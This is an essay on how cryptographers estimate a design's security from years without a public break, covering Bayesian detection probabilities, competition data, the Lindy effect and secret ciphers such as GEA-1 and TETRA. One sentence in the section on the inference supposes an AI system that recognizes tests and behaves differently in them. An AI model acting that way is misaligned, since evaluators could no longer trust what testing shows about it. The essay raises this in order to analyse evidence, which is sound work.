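# Inferring security from years without a successful attack

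## Why cryptographers rely on failed attacks as evidence

Cryptography is the design of methods that keep outsiders from reading, altering or forging information. Cryptanalysis is the study of how to defeat those methods. Banks, phones and web browsers depend on cryptographic designs that nobody has proved secure, and nobody knows how to prove any design secure except for one that is impractical. Cryptographers trust the designs in use mainly because skilled people have tried to break them and failed. An unbroken record is a period in which a design was open to attack and no break became known. Some unbroken records are much stronger evidence of security than others.

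A cipher uses a secret value, called the key, to turn a readable message into an unreadable ciphertext. In a symmetric cipher, the sender and receiver share one key. The best-known example is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a US standard since 2001; AES-128 is the version with a 128-bit key. In a public-key system, the owner has two keys, a public one that anyone can use to encrypt and a private one for decrypting. In a signature scheme, the owner uses a private key to attach a value to a document. Anyone can check that value with the public key, but only the owner should be able to produce it. A hash function condenses data of any length into a short string of fixed length, and nobody should be able to find two inputs with the same output (a collision).

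An attacker can always try every key, and designers can make that hopeless by lengthening the key. But a long key does not rule out a shortcut. The cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10^26. According to course notes from Rutgers University, an analyst can break it by counting letters instead of trying keys, because the most common symbol in an English ciphertext probably stands for a common English letter.

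### Why there is no proof

The one-time pad is the exception. The sender compares each bit of the message with one bit of the key, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, and the receiver repeats the operation with the same key to recover the message. The key must be truly random, at least as long as the message, and never reused. Every message of that length then fits the ciphertext under some key, so even an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power learns nothing about the message beyond its length. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that this kind of secrecy requires a key with at least as much uncertainty as the message, and people who can deliver such a key in secret could usually deliver the message the same way.

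Every other cipher is designed only to make an attack require too much computation to be practical. That takes a key too long to find by searching and the absence of any shortcut. Arithmetic can show that a key is long enough. Proving that there is no shortcut would mean showing that every possible algorithm, including those no one has thought of yet, needs at least some enormous number of steps. Mathematicians call such a result a lower bound, and *On Incentives and Cryptanalysis* (Heninger, 2024) remarks that complexity theory has no strong ones. The Rutgers notes state that nobody can ever prove the absence of a shortcut, which goes a little too far, since nobody has shown that such a proof is impossible.

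The obstacle to proving a cipher secure is the P versus NP problem, which has been open since the early 1970s. It asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Anyone with a message and its ciphertext can quickly check a guessed key by encrypting the message and comparing the results. If P equals NP, then efficient attacks exist on every cipher whose key is much shorter than the messages it protects, so a proof that some family of these ciphers resists all efficient attacks would also settle P versus NP. A proof that P and NP differ would not be enough to show that a cipher is secure, because it would show only that some checkable problems are hard in the worst case as they grow, whereas a cipher needs nearly all keys of one particular length to be hard to find.

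Many public-key designs come with a theorem, called a security reduction, showing that anyone who could break the design could also solve some other problem, such as factoring a large number. A reduction is useful because it can rule out attacks that bypass the hard problem, but it doesn't show that the problem is hard. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, uses this gap to criticize the advice to use only systems with reductions. He argues that if the reduction must be from a "hard problem", someone still has to decide which problems are hard, and that if any reduction is enough, every system qualifies, since any system X is provably as secure as X.

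People decide which problems are hard by trying to solve them and failing. The running time of the best general factoring method has kept the same mathematical form since the early 1990s. Yet Heninger reports that two specialists, Emmanuel Thomé and Antoine Joux, think the true difficulty of factoring is quasi-polynomial, which would make it far easier than any known method does. Thomé also complained to her that users treat a hardness assumption as "something you can store for good". Symmetric ciphers and hash functions mostly lack even a reduction to a problem believed to be hard, as Aumasson (2020) acknowledges in *Too Much Crypto*, so nearly all the evidence for their security is that attacks on the designs themselves have failed.

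### Whose failures count

A designer's failure to break his own cipher is weak evidence that it is secure. He removes the flaws he can see, so he will find none in the finished cipher whether or not it is sound. Bruce Schneier (1998), in his security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, told amateurs that anyone, beginner or leading expert, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break". In a later post, *Schneier's Law*, he credits the writer Cory Doctorow with naming the maxim and traces the idea back to Charles Babbage in 1864. Aumasson uses the same name for a different saying, that attacks always get better.

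Schneier wrote that it is hard to create an algorithm that nobody else can break after years of analysis, and that only years of analysis by the best cryptographers can show that someone has done so. He gave designers' own analysis some weight too. His team spent more than 1,000 hours attacking simplified versions and variants of its cipher Twofish, and he attributed the cipher's strength to that work. But he thought the analysis deserved confidence only because everyone on the team had already broken other people's designs. A story in the same memo shows what happens without that experience. An amateur kept patching his cipher after each break and pestering a cryptographer, who gave him three envelopes, each containing a different attack. The cryptographer told him to read one and come back when he had found the other two, but he never returned.

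Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system must stay secure even when the adversary knows everything about it except the key. The usual reason is practical, since methods leak through reverse engineering, defection and capture, and a user can replace a key much faster than a method. The principle matters just as much for evidence, because outsiders can only attack a design they can read. If the designer of a secret cipher reports that nobody has broken it, that may be only because nobody has seen it, and in Schneier's experience unpublished ciphers are most often very weak.

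Public competitions organize attempts to break new cryptographic designs. A standards body publishes requirements and a deadline, teams submit complete designs, and anyone may publish attacks on them while the organizer narrows the field in rounds to one or more winners. *Cryptographic competitions* (Bernstein, 2024) surveys seven, beginning with the 1970s contest that produced the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The AES competition narrowed 15 designs to 5 after 14 months and to a single winner after 28. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose a similar process for public-key designs meant to withstand quantum computers, and it posted 69 complete submissions the following year. In its *Evaluation Criteria*, NIST set up an internal panel, promised to publish the panel's analyses and urged outsiders to publish their own.

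### What counts as a break

A break is a publicly shown way to defeat a design's claimed security property with less work than an attack was supposed to require.

Whether an attack counts as successful depends on which security property the designers claimed. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the adversary submits chosen ciphertexts and learns something from how the system decrypts them. The designers of HILA5, a candidate in NIST's competition, claimed resistance to such attacks, and four researchers disproved the claim with an attack that used fewer than 6,000 queries. Another team published a fast chosen-ciphertext attack on LEDAkem, but Bernstein does not count it because LEDAkem's designers had never promised to resist such attacks. An attack can also succeed without reading any messages. Giophantus's designers had promised that nobody could tell which of two messages a ciphertext contained,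 but researchers did so with an advantage of about 90% over guessing.

For the minimum security level in its competition, NIST required attacks to need "computational resources comparable to or greater than those required for key search" on a cipher with a 128-bit key, such as AES-128. It estimated that search at 2^143 elementary logic operations, or "gates". A forum post titled *Update on category 1 security* uses the price of bitcoin-mining equipment to convert this to about 2^64 dollars, or 18 quintillion. By its estimate, an attack of this size is roughly 6 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond what a nation state might manage. When an attack succeeds only sometimes, cryptanalysts divide the amount of computation by the chance of success. One attack on LEDAcrypt, LEDAkem's successor, takes about 2^49 AES operations but recovers only one key in 2^48, so it is rated at about 2^97 operations.

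AES-128 meets the lowest category by definition, as the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda points out. NIST still uses it as a benchmark despite quantum computers, according to The Quantum Insider's *Cryptologist Finds AES-128 Likely Safe From Quantum Attack* (2026), because the quantum search method known as Grover's algorithm needs very long uninterrupted runs, and splitting the work among many machines removes much of its advantage. The benchmark is somewhat circular, because the figure of 2^143 counts the work of trying keys, and the belief that nobody can do much better against AES is itself inferred from the lack of a successful attack so far.

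On this definition, the machine that searched all of DES's 56-bit keys in 1998 did not break DES, because it did the work that a 56-bit key was meant to require, which had become feasible by then. The best published key-recovery attack on full AES-128 is not a break either. On paper it takes 2^126.18 steps instead of 2^128, but it also needs 2^88 pairs of messages and ciphertexts, and Aumasson judges that it would take more resources overall than plain search. He would call a design "broken" only when someone could carry out the attack now or soon, and would call a 256-bit cipher with a 2^220 attack merely "attacked". That usage helps people decide whether to replace a cipher. The definition used here is more useful for judging records, because an attack that takes 2^36 times less work than the design promised shows that the designers misjudged it, even if no one will ever run the attack.

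Some breaks are indisputable, such as the attack that recovered the secret of the candidate Edon-K in less than a minute. Others are estimates that depend on what one counts. In August 2016 NIST put the work needed to find a collision in the hash function SHA-256 at "128 bits"; in December it gave 2^146 gates. NIST had changed the scale, and finding a collision was no harder than before. Memory complicates these estimates most, since some attacks need so much of it that fetching data takes more resources than computing. When the literature leaves it unclear whether an attack beats AES-128 key search, Bernstein classifies the design as unbroken, and he warns repeatedly that the true number of failures could be much higher than his count.

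### The inference

The argument from an unbroken record to security then has four premises:

1. The design was public, and so were the property and the cost it promised.
2. Capable people tried to break it.
3. If anyone had succeeded, the success would have become known.
4. No success has become known.

Therefore the design is probably secure.

Schneier (1999), in *Crypto-Gram*, compared relying on failed attacks to choosing a medicine, where a sensible patient prefers the antibiotic with decades of research behind it to a powder that might work. The comparison holds only in part, because researchers in a drug trial can observe patients getting better, while cryptographers can observe only that no attack has been reported. Estimating the probability that a design is secure from that record requires two numbers. One is the detection probability, the chance that the scrutiny the design received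 would have found a break if one existed. The other is the prior, the chance that a design of its kind is breakable, estimated before looking at its own record.

The easiest premise to check for a cipher is usually that its design is public. This is harder to grant for a commercial AI system whose developer keeps the inner workings private. A cipher also computes the same function for a tester as for a criminal, so nobody lists this as a premise. That assumption would fail for an AI system that recognizes tests and behaves differently in them.

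The hours experts have spent attacking a design are a better measure than its age of whether capable people have tried to break it. Schneier observed that experts look at what is interesting or publishable and ignore most of the rest, so an old design may have had little scrutiny. Failed attempts are rarely published, which makes the work hard to see even where it took place.

The premise that successful attacks become known can be false even when all public researchers work honestly. While working on DES, IBM's designers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful general method of attack, and built the cipher to resist it. The method did not appear in the open literature until 1990. Paul Kocher told Heninger that attack work gets most of the budget and the glory in the classified world, the opposite of academia. When a design is broken after many years without a known successful attack,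 the break tests both this premise and the premise that enough effort went into attacking it. Either the right people had not looked hard enough, or someone had found the flaw and kept quiet. Bernstein insists that such a design "was never secure", even while it seemed so.

Reasonable people can disagree about whether a scheme has already been broken when some estimates of the computation required by known attacks are above the security target and others are below it. This is currently the case for lattice encryption, a leading family of post-quantum designs.

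To test directly whether a design that has survived years of attack is probably secure, we can collect many designs that had survived public attack at some date and count how many were broken later. Competition results make this possible. Cryptographers expect different answers. Aumasson believes that AES will likely outlast the human species unbroken, because two decades of attacks have brought steadily smaller gains. Bernstein holds that the field has no procedure for reliably evaluating an algorithm's security level. They are partly talking about different things, since Aumasson limits his optimism to symmetric designs. He cites a spectacular failure elsewhere, in a class of elliptic curves whose estimated security dropped from 128 bits to 59.

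## Turning an unbroken record into a probability

Let q be the prior probability that a design is breakable, and let d be the detection probability, the chance that researchers would have publicly broken it by now if it is. A design can then be unbroken today in two ways. It may be sound, which has probability 1 − q, or it may be breakable although no break became known, which has probability q(1 − d). The two add up to 1 − qd, and the breakable part of that total is the answer:

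probability that an unbroken design is breakable = q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. For example, if 50 of 100 designs are breakable and d is 0.9, researchers break 45 of those 50. That leaves 55 unbroken designs, of which 5, or about 9%, are breakable. If d is 0.5, they break 25, and 25 of the remaining 75, or 33%, are breakable. If d is 0, they break none, and the probability stays at 50% no matter how long the record is.

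| Prior (q) | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 47% | 8.3% |

An unbroken record multiplies the odds that a design is breakable by 1 − d, where d is the probability that scrutiny would have found a flaw if there were one. The result depends heavily on the prior. A design with a 90% prior chance of being breakable that survives scrutiny able to find nine flaws in ten is about as doubtful as an even-odds design that nobody has examined. Someone who starts at even odds and wants less than a 1% chance that the design is breakable needs a d of about 0.99.

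A published cipher either has a flaw or does not, so q describes the assessor's knowledge. A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, calls this kind of probability epistemic and contrasts it with aleatory probability, which belongs to the system itself, such as the rate at which a machine fails. Two competent assessors can give different values of q for the same cipher, but if they agree on d, they must agree on how strong the record is as evidence.

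### What the detection probability includes

A break counts towards d only if it is both found and published. Suppose researchers would find a flaw with probability 0.9, but whoever found it would keep it secret with probability 0.2. Then d is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If a design started at even odds of being breakable and no break has been published, the probability that it is breakable is now 22%. It would be 9% if finders always published.

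Both q and d must also refer to the same kind of break. An assessor who counts every attack that takes less work than the design promises, including those that no one could ever run, will arrive at a high q. Combining that q with a d that describes how reliably researchers find practical attacks would be a mistake, because theoretical shortcuts may be easier or harder to find than practical ones, depending on the design.

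A second team's search adds less evidence the more it overlaps with the first. If two teams each have a 0.5 chance of finding a flaw that exists, and their chances are independent, the probability that both miss it is 0.25. That makes d 0.75 and lowers an even prior to 20%. But if the second team tries the same methods in the same order, it will fail wherever the first team failed, so d remains 0.5 and the probability stays at 33%. Real teams fall somewhere between these two cases.

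Even independent work has diminishing returns, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose half of all breakable designs have an easy flaw, which a year of work finds with probability 0.9, and half have a hard one, which a year of work finds with probability 0.1. In the first year d is 0.5. Most of the breakable designs that survive it have hard flaws, so the second year of work finds flaws in only 18% of them. The combined d after two years is therefore 0.59. Assuming that the second year was as effective as the first would give 0.75.

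Software testers have seen the same pattern. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a command and control system whose faults engineers fixed as they appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that are triggered often tend to be found first, and the remaining ones can cause failures extremely rarely. The paper cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

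In cryptanalysis, however, d may not follow a smooth curve, because a new method can turn a whole class of hard flaws into easy ones. d may barely move for years and then jump within a month. If the design survives that month, its record becomes much stronger. Putting a number on d requires some account of who looked for flaws and what methods they used.

### Estimating the numbers from past designs

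Nobody can observe q or d for a single design, but a large collection of past designs gives some idea of both. In his survey of competitions, Bernstein gives each new proposal a probability p(M) that someone publishes a break within M months. As M grows, p(M) rises towards a limit, p(∞). He assumes that the public eventually finds every attack that an attacker will find, which he admits is optimistic. p(∞) is then the probability that a proposal is breakable.

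Now suppose that a competition picks a winner at random from the submissions that remain unbroken after 36 months. The winner is breakable with probability

(p(∞) − p(36)) / (1 − p(36))

This is the earlier formula in different notation. The limit p(∞) is q, and p(36) is qd, the chance that a design is breakable and that someone publishes the break within 36 months. The detection probability d for 36 months of public scrutiny is therefore p(36)/p(∞).

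Bernstein illustrates this with 1,000 hypothetical proposals. Researchers break 100 of them within 36 months and another 10 between 36 and 180 months. Of the 900 still unbroken at 36 months, at least 10 were breakable, so a competition winner chosen from them is breakable with probability at least 10/900, or about 1.1%. He asks why cryptographers worry about a 2^−64 chance that a user chooses a weak key if they accept a risk above 1% that the winner is breakable.

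The figure is a minimum because the data stop at 180 months. If no more breaks come, q is 11% and the probability of detection in the first 36 months was 0.91. If another 10 designs are broken in later decades, q was 12%, the detection probability was 0.83, and the winner's risk was 2.2%. The 15 years of data fit both cases, so an estimate of d from past breaks is somewhat too high unless the last break has already happened.

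The hypothetical numbers are mild. Bernstein's real data start with the AES competition, where researchers broke 5 of the 15 submissions within 12 months, so p(12) is roughly 1/3. He says that a much larger collection should replace this one. He also assumes that breaks of different proposals are independent. This assumption can be badly wrong when proposals share a mathematical idea, since one discovery may break ten of them in a week. Ten late breaks with a common cause are weaker evidence about the next decade than ten unrelated ones, even though they give the same fraction.

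Competitions also pick survivors non-randomly, often favoring speed. Bernstein extends the model by giving faster designs their own curve, p1(M). With many fast submissions, the winner will almost certainly be fast, so its risk depends on p1 rather than the average. Suppose half of the 1,000 proposals are fast, and they account for 60 of the 100 early breaks and 8 of the 10 late ones. A fast survivor is then breakable with probability at least 8/440, or 1.8%, and a slow survivor with probability at least 2/460, or 0.4%. Bernstein does not claim that fast designs are riskier, and he allows that data might show the opposite. Either way, an assessor should take q from designs selected in the same way as the one being assessed.

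A competition that discards every publicly broken design has no failures on the day it announces its choice, as Bernstein notes in his paper on selection risks. The procedure guarantees that record, so only later years of attack can test the choice.

### A model in which every design is breakable

Brown (2021), in *Layering diverse cryptography to lower future secret attack risks*, makes a harsher assumption. In his model, as Bernstein summarizes it, every cryptosystem is breakable, and the chance that someone has found the break is 1 − e^(−At), which approaches 100% as the search time t grows. The rate A differs from one design to another.

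If q is 1, the formula at the start of this section gives 1 for every d below 1, so no number of failed attacks can make a design more likely to be sound. A long record can only suggest that A is small, and so that a break may be far off.

Brown uses this to estimate the benefit of layering, which means encrypting with two unrelated designs so that an attacker must break both. If attackers discover breaks in each design at a rate of 2% a year, the chance of a break over 30 years is 45% for one design and about 20% for two, assuming the discoveries are independent. Brown argues that this independence matters most for data that must stay secret for a long time, because attackers will have longer to find a break. He concludes that layering is worth the extra overhead for highly sensitive data.

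The 20% depends entirely on independence, and experience with software gives reason to doubt it. Engineers have had separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. Littlewood and Strigini report that this improved reliability much less than independence would have, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. Two ciphers built on different mathematics may do better than two programs written from the same specification, but the assumption of independence needs to be justified in each case.

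Bernstein objects that the model is hard to test, and he sees no obvious way to extend it so that it makes testable predictions. Each design has its own rate, so a break fits the model, and the absence of one can be put down to too little searching. He is right about a single design. But one could assume that the rates of many designs follow a common distribution, estimate that distribution from old breaks, and predict how many of today's unbroken designs will be broken within ten years. That prediction could turn out wrong. Many of the rates might still be so close to zero that no one would find a break in a thousand years, and no feasible amount of data could distinguish those designs from secure ones. A model in which every design can be broken would then give nearly the same forecasts as one in which some designs are secure.

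The claim that every design is breakable also goes beyond the evidence. The best published key-recovery attack on full AES-128 is theoretical and only slightly faster than trying every key. Nobody has shown whether a practical attack exists. Assuming that every design is breakable is still a reasonable precaution, particularly for someone deciding whether to pay for a second layer of protection.

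### Breakable, about to be broken, or already broken in secret

People who ask whether a design is safe may want to know whether it can be broken, whether someone will publish a break next year, or whether someone already has a secret one. These possibilities have different probabilities, and the same record can be reassuring about one but nearly useless for judging another.

The table is for a design that started at even odds of having a flaw and has gone 25 years without a public break. It compares two assumptions about how easily public researchers would find a flaw if there were one. The last column is for the case where a secret agency has worked on the design for the same 25 years, independently and exactly as well as the public researchers.

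| Yearly chance of public discovery, if breakable | Design is breakable | Public break next year | Agency already has a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7% | 0.7% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 44% | 0.4% | 9.7% |

The design in the lower row is more than six times as likely to be breakable, but someone who saw only the forecast for next year would prefer it, because a successful attack on it is less likely to be reported that year. Any flaw it has is well hidden, so 25 years without a successful attack were to be expected whether or not it has one.

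If an agency had better methods than the public, the figures in the last column would be higher, though never higher than those in the column for breakable designs, since nobody can have a break that does not exist. Attackers have been ahead in at least one documented case. Researchers publicly broke the hash function MD5 in 2004. In 2012, the Flame malware was found to have been exploiting MD5 collisions since at least 2010, using a variant of the published attack that was new to outside experts. According to an analysis that Bernstein cites, it was not unreasonable to think that the attackers' cryptanalysis came before the public work on forging certificates with MD5.

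The relevant probability depends on the use. A bank that can replace a signature scheme within a week of a public break is mostly concerned about secret breaks. A government encrypting files today that must stay secret until 2060 must consider whether the design is breakable at all, because an opponent can store the ciphertext and wait for a break.

### Rules for failure-free operation

Statisticians and engineers have rules for judging something that has never failed, and people sometimes apply them to ciphers. Pierre-Simon Laplace considered an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white balls. Someone draws a ball n times, putting it back each time, and sees only white. If every possible share of black balls was equally likely at the start, the probability that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession. If each year since AES became a standard in 2001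 counts as one white draw, the rule gives a probability of 1/27, or 3.7%, for a break next year.

Another common rule, the "rule of three", gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If a failure has probability p in each trial, n trials in a row are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. After 300 clean trials the limit is 1%, because any higher failure rate would have produced such a clean run less than 5% of the time. For 25 clean years the limit is about 12% a year, though the exact solution is 11.3% because the approximation is loose when n is small. This is a confidence limit, and a prior would be needed to say that p is below 3/n with probability 95%.

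Littlewood and Strigini applied this kind of reasoning to software on which lives depend. Rules for civil transport aircraft called for fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour, and one requirement for urban trains was 10^−12 per hour. Demands of that kind prompted the paper, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled. They asked what an engineer may conclude when a program has run for t0 hours without failing. If failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and the engineer begins with no opinion about that rate, the probability of surviving another t hours is

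t0 / (t0 + t)

So there is a 50% chance that the program will run for another t0 hours. To expect a median of 10^9 hours before the next failure, the engineer would first have to watch the program run for 10^9 hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

An engineer who does have a prior opinion can reach a stronger conclusion, but that conclusion then depends mostly on the opinion. In the simplest version of their model, a prior acts like failure-free hours that the program has already completed. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median of a million must start with a credit of 999,000. They considered whether a developer's past successes could justify such a credit. If a method has produced n successes in n attempts, the expected chance of success on the next attempt is only (n + 1)/(n + 2), and even that figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.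 They found no convincing measure of resemblance for software. The problem is worse in cryptography, because a designer whose last three ciphers are unbroken cannot be sure that these were successes.

The formula t0/(t0 + t) is also the exact form of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer futures ahead of them. The usual example is that a book in print for forty years can expect another forty. Ord (2023) showed in *The Lindy Effect* that this can happen even if the object doesn't grow sturdier with age, although some accounts explain the effect that way. Suppose an object has a constant chance of ending in each period and nobody knows the rate, which could lie anywhere between zero and some maximum. The longer the object lasts, the less plausible the high rates become, so the estimated risk falls roughly as 1 divided by the object's age, even though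 the actual risk stays constant.

That description suits a cipher well. AES computes the same function as it did in 2001, and only the evidence about it has improved. But Laplace's rule and the standard Lindy formula, like Brown's model, give survival forever a probability of zero. A sound cipher has a discovery rate of exactly zero, and a smooth prior over all possible rates puts no weight on that single value. The basic formula does put weight on it, through the term 1 − q. Ord discusses permanent survival only in a footnote, where he observes that if an object can last forever, the probability that it will do so rises with its age. The probability of soundness likewise rises as d grows.

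Age alone is also a poor guide when something else is known. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critique of the astrophysicist Richard Gott's rule, which gives the same formula, argues that many processes have characteristic time scales and that these belong in the prior. For ciphers, one such time scale is how soon after publication most breaks tend to occur. If nearly all of them occur in the first five years, surviving from year 20 to year 25 is much less informative than surviving the first five, although the Lindy formula treats all the years alike.

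### Why a search for a flaw is different

The rules for estimating a failure probability from failure-free operation assume that trials are independent, that the failure rate is constant, and that conditions resemble real use. Software that runs an aircraft can come close to meeting all three conditions, but a cipher under attack usually meets none.

Only attempted attacks should count as trials, not ordinary uses. People have encrypted a vast number of messages with AES, and the rule of three would turn that number into a minute failure rate, but honest users are not looking for a flaw. If a program reveals its key on one input in 2^64, the chance that anyone has hit that input after a trillion ordinary runs is about 1 in 20 million. The rule of three then gives a limit of 3 failures per trillion runs. That limit is correct for ordinary runs, but an attacker who works out which input to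 send will succeed every time. Littlewood and Strigini warn that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs in operation, and in security the attacker chooses those inputs.

Attempts at attack are not independent either. A second draw from Laplace's urn can produce a different color, but repeating a failed attack on the same cipher will normally produce the same failure, so a thousand repetitions count as one trial. Even different attacks usually rely on the same published techniques, so an obstacle that stops one may stop most of them. A break in a widely used cipher also affects all its users at once, whereas a software fault may bring down one aircraft and leave the others flying. The danger of a break therefore does not average out over a large number of users.

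The rate of discovery also changes. It falls when researchers have exhausted the obvious ideas or lost interest, and rises when somebody invents a technique or brings in new resources. Ord shows that some Lindy effect survives even if the underlying risk grows as a power of time, but disappears if the risk grows exponentially. A recent result suggests that the rate for ciphers may be changing. The AI company Anthropic published a new key-recovery attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that was partway through evaluation for a future standard. According to the blog post *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, the attack would still take exponential time, but it roughly halves the scheme's security in bits. The years when only academic teams were searching are a doubtful guide to the rate of discovery once AI companies join in.

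The requirement that tests resemble use is the hardest to meet by collecting more data. For a cipher, "use" includes attack by the most capable opponent it will ever face, but the record contains only attacks by people willing to publish. If that opponent has better methods, more computers or more time, then the cipher has been tested only under easier conditions, however long its clean public record.

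## Counting expert attention instead of years

A year in which nobody works on a cipher adds nothing to the detection probability d. People count years anyway because a publication date is much easier to look up than the amount of work. Bernstein considers two reasons why the public may need years to find an attack. One is that the attack may depend on a long chain of ideas, each building on the last, so extra people could not speed it up. The other, which he thinks is the simpler explanation, is that few experts are able and willing to do public cryptanalysis, and they have a huge number of proposals to look at. If he is right, an assessor should estimate how much expert labor a particular design received.

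### What to count

The record starts when outsiders could first read the full specification, not when the design was invented or first used in a product. The time since then is only an upper limit on how long experts have studied it. A vendor can make the period look longer by publishing most of a standard but withholding the cipher inside it.

Person-years of skilled work would be the best measure, but almost nobody records them. IBM is known to have spent 17 person-years on DES in the 1970s. European experts whom Bernstein quotes called the effort to evaluate the five AES finalists "very limited" by comparison. That was a fair warning about AES in 2000, but the IBM total is a doubtful benchmark because the work came from the cipher's own designers, and some of it presumably went into building DES instead of attacking it. An hour from someone who has broken other ciphers also counts for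 more than a newcomer's.

Attack papers are easier to count than expert attention, but the count misses work that led nowhere and exaggerates work that led to small improvements. Universities pay cryptographers mainly to publish, as Bernstein complains of his own profession, so a famous cipher attracts papers that slightly improve an attack nobody could run. Counting independent teams helps, but papers from different universities may share authors and software.

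Many teams may know the same mathematics. SIKE, a public-key candidate that went unbroken for eleven years, was broken with ideas that most people studying it had not been using. An assessor can list the techniques researchers have tried on a design, then look for untried ones that worked on similar designs. Designers can pad such a list by naming a dozen standard attacks in their own documentation and dismissing each in a paragraph.

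More of the work on a system is visible when researchers can publish their failures. Those who fail to break a full symmetric cipher can often publish an attack on a version with fewer rounds. A failed idea for attacking a public-key system may produce nothing publishable. Rewards also affect how hard people look for attacks and whether they reveal what they find.

Work on related designs counts to the extent that an attack on one would carry over to the other. Bernstein describes how attacks often carry over in steps, with one analyst extending an attack on function F to function G and another extending the attack on G to function H. Years of failure to break F are therefore some evidence about H, even if few people have studied H itself. The usual misuse of this argument is to credit a new design with the record of a famous related one, when the earlier work never tested the extra structure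 added to the new design for speed.

None of these measures gives d directly. If someone collected effort figures for many past designs, Bernstein's curve p(M) could use person-years instead of months, and an assessor could estimate d from the share of known breaks found within a given amount of work. No such collection seems to exist, so for now the measures are most useful for ranking designs and for spotting those where d must be low because an essential ingredient is missing.

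### Designs that outsiders could not read

In the 1990s mobile phones began using a secret cipher called GEA-1 to encrypt data connections. An anonymous source eventually gave it to a team of academics from Germany, France and Norway, who published a break in June 2021. According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021), GEA-1 generates keys in three parts, two of which are almost identical, which makes the keys relatively easy to guess. The team estimated that such properties were about as likely to arise by chance as getting all six numbers right in the German lottery twice in a row, and concluded that someone had weakened the cipher deliberately. Its successor, GEA-2, was hardly more secure, though its weakness was apparently unintentional. Phone standards had prohibited GEA-1 since 2013, but the team still found it in then-current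 Android and iOS phones.

Police forces, ambulance services and armies in over 100 countries use a radio system called TETRA. The European standards body ETSI standardized it in 1995 and showed its ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4, only to approved parties who signed non-disclosure agreements. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, recovered three of the four by exploiting software flaws in a Motorola radio. TEA1 accepts an 80-bit key but compresses it to 32 bits before encrypting. That leaves about 4 billion possible keys instead of 10^24, and a single consumer graphics card tried them all in 52 seconds.

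GEA-1 and TEA1 had each been in service for more than two decades without a public break, but the first public analysis of each cipher broke it. Neither cipher therefore had any unbroken period after disclosure.

TETRA is also a case where successful attackers kept quiet. Meijer and colleagues learned that researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had obtained TEA1 from an anonymous source and found the same weakness, but did not intend to publish it. Engineers who read the specification under a non-disclosure agreement could have noticed it too. Someone who finds a weakness in a secret design may be so unlikely to publish it that d stays near zero even if many people have studied the design.

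Publishing part of the standard did not attract enough scrutiny either. TETRA radios set their clocks from broadcasts that anyone can forge. An attacker can therefore make a radio encrypt new messages with a stream of bits it has already used, which helps to reveal the old messages. Meijer and colleagues rated this flaw critical, and anyone could have found it in the public documents. They suspect that the secrecy of the ciphers put researchers off the whole system.

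The team suggested adding a separate layer of end-to-end encryption, but warned that they could not vouch for products they had been unable to inspect. Schneier (2025) reports in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* that the team later examined one of these products and found that it reduced a 128-bit key to 56 bits.

TEA3, the version for emergency services outside Europe, is still unbroken. The first in-depth public study, *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* by Alich, Askeland and colleagues, found that the part of the cipher holding the 80-bit key splits into two 40-bit parts. Its contents therefore repeat after roughly 2^40 steps, when a better design could have reached 2^80. If a public input called the initialization vector were at least 32 bits long, this would allow a faster-than-generic attack on about three-quarters of all keys. The vector is 29 bits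 long, and the team could not turn the weakness into a practical attack. Still, TEA3 has not earned much confidence, because its first serious examination came within three bits of finding such an attack.

### Attacks on weakened versions

A symmetric cipher scrambles its input by repeating a similar step, called a round, many times. AES-128 has 10 rounds. Researchers who cannot break all 10 try versions with 5, 6 or 7. Aumasson regards the resulting papers as negative results, since the researchers failed to attack the full cipher. He thinks the worst sign is having no published attacks at all.

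People can draw opposite conclusions from a partial attack. Aumasson's *Cryptanalysis vs. Reality* gives the example of LANE, a candidate hash function. Analysts showed how to produce collisions in its main building block in 2^96 steps. The attack did not extend to the whole function, but it invalidated the designers' security proof and eliminated LANE from the competition. Someone could conclude that LANE is weak because a component broke, or strong because the full function held. Both conclusions have some basis. The attack shows that skilled people tried to break LANE, which raises d, but it also exposes a structural weakness, which is a reason to raise the estimate of q.

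Changes over time in the computation attacks require help separate the two effects. The figures below come from Aumasson's paper, his slides for it, and his later review, *6 years after too much crypto* (Aumasson, 2025). Bernstein designed the cipher ChaCha, which usually has 20 rounds.

| Version attacked | Steps needed, by year |
|---|---|
| AES, 5 of 10 rounds | 2^45 (1998), 2^35 (2000), about 2^16 (2019) |
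| AES, 6 of 10 rounds | 2^72 (1998), 2^44 (2000) |
| ChaCha, 7 of 20 rounds | 2^248 (2008), 2^235 (2019), 2^148 (2025) |

In November 2025 the best practical attack on AES still reached only six rounds, as it had in 2000. Researchers had clearly not lost interest, because the work needed to attack five rounds fell by a factor of several hundred thousand between 2000 and 2019.

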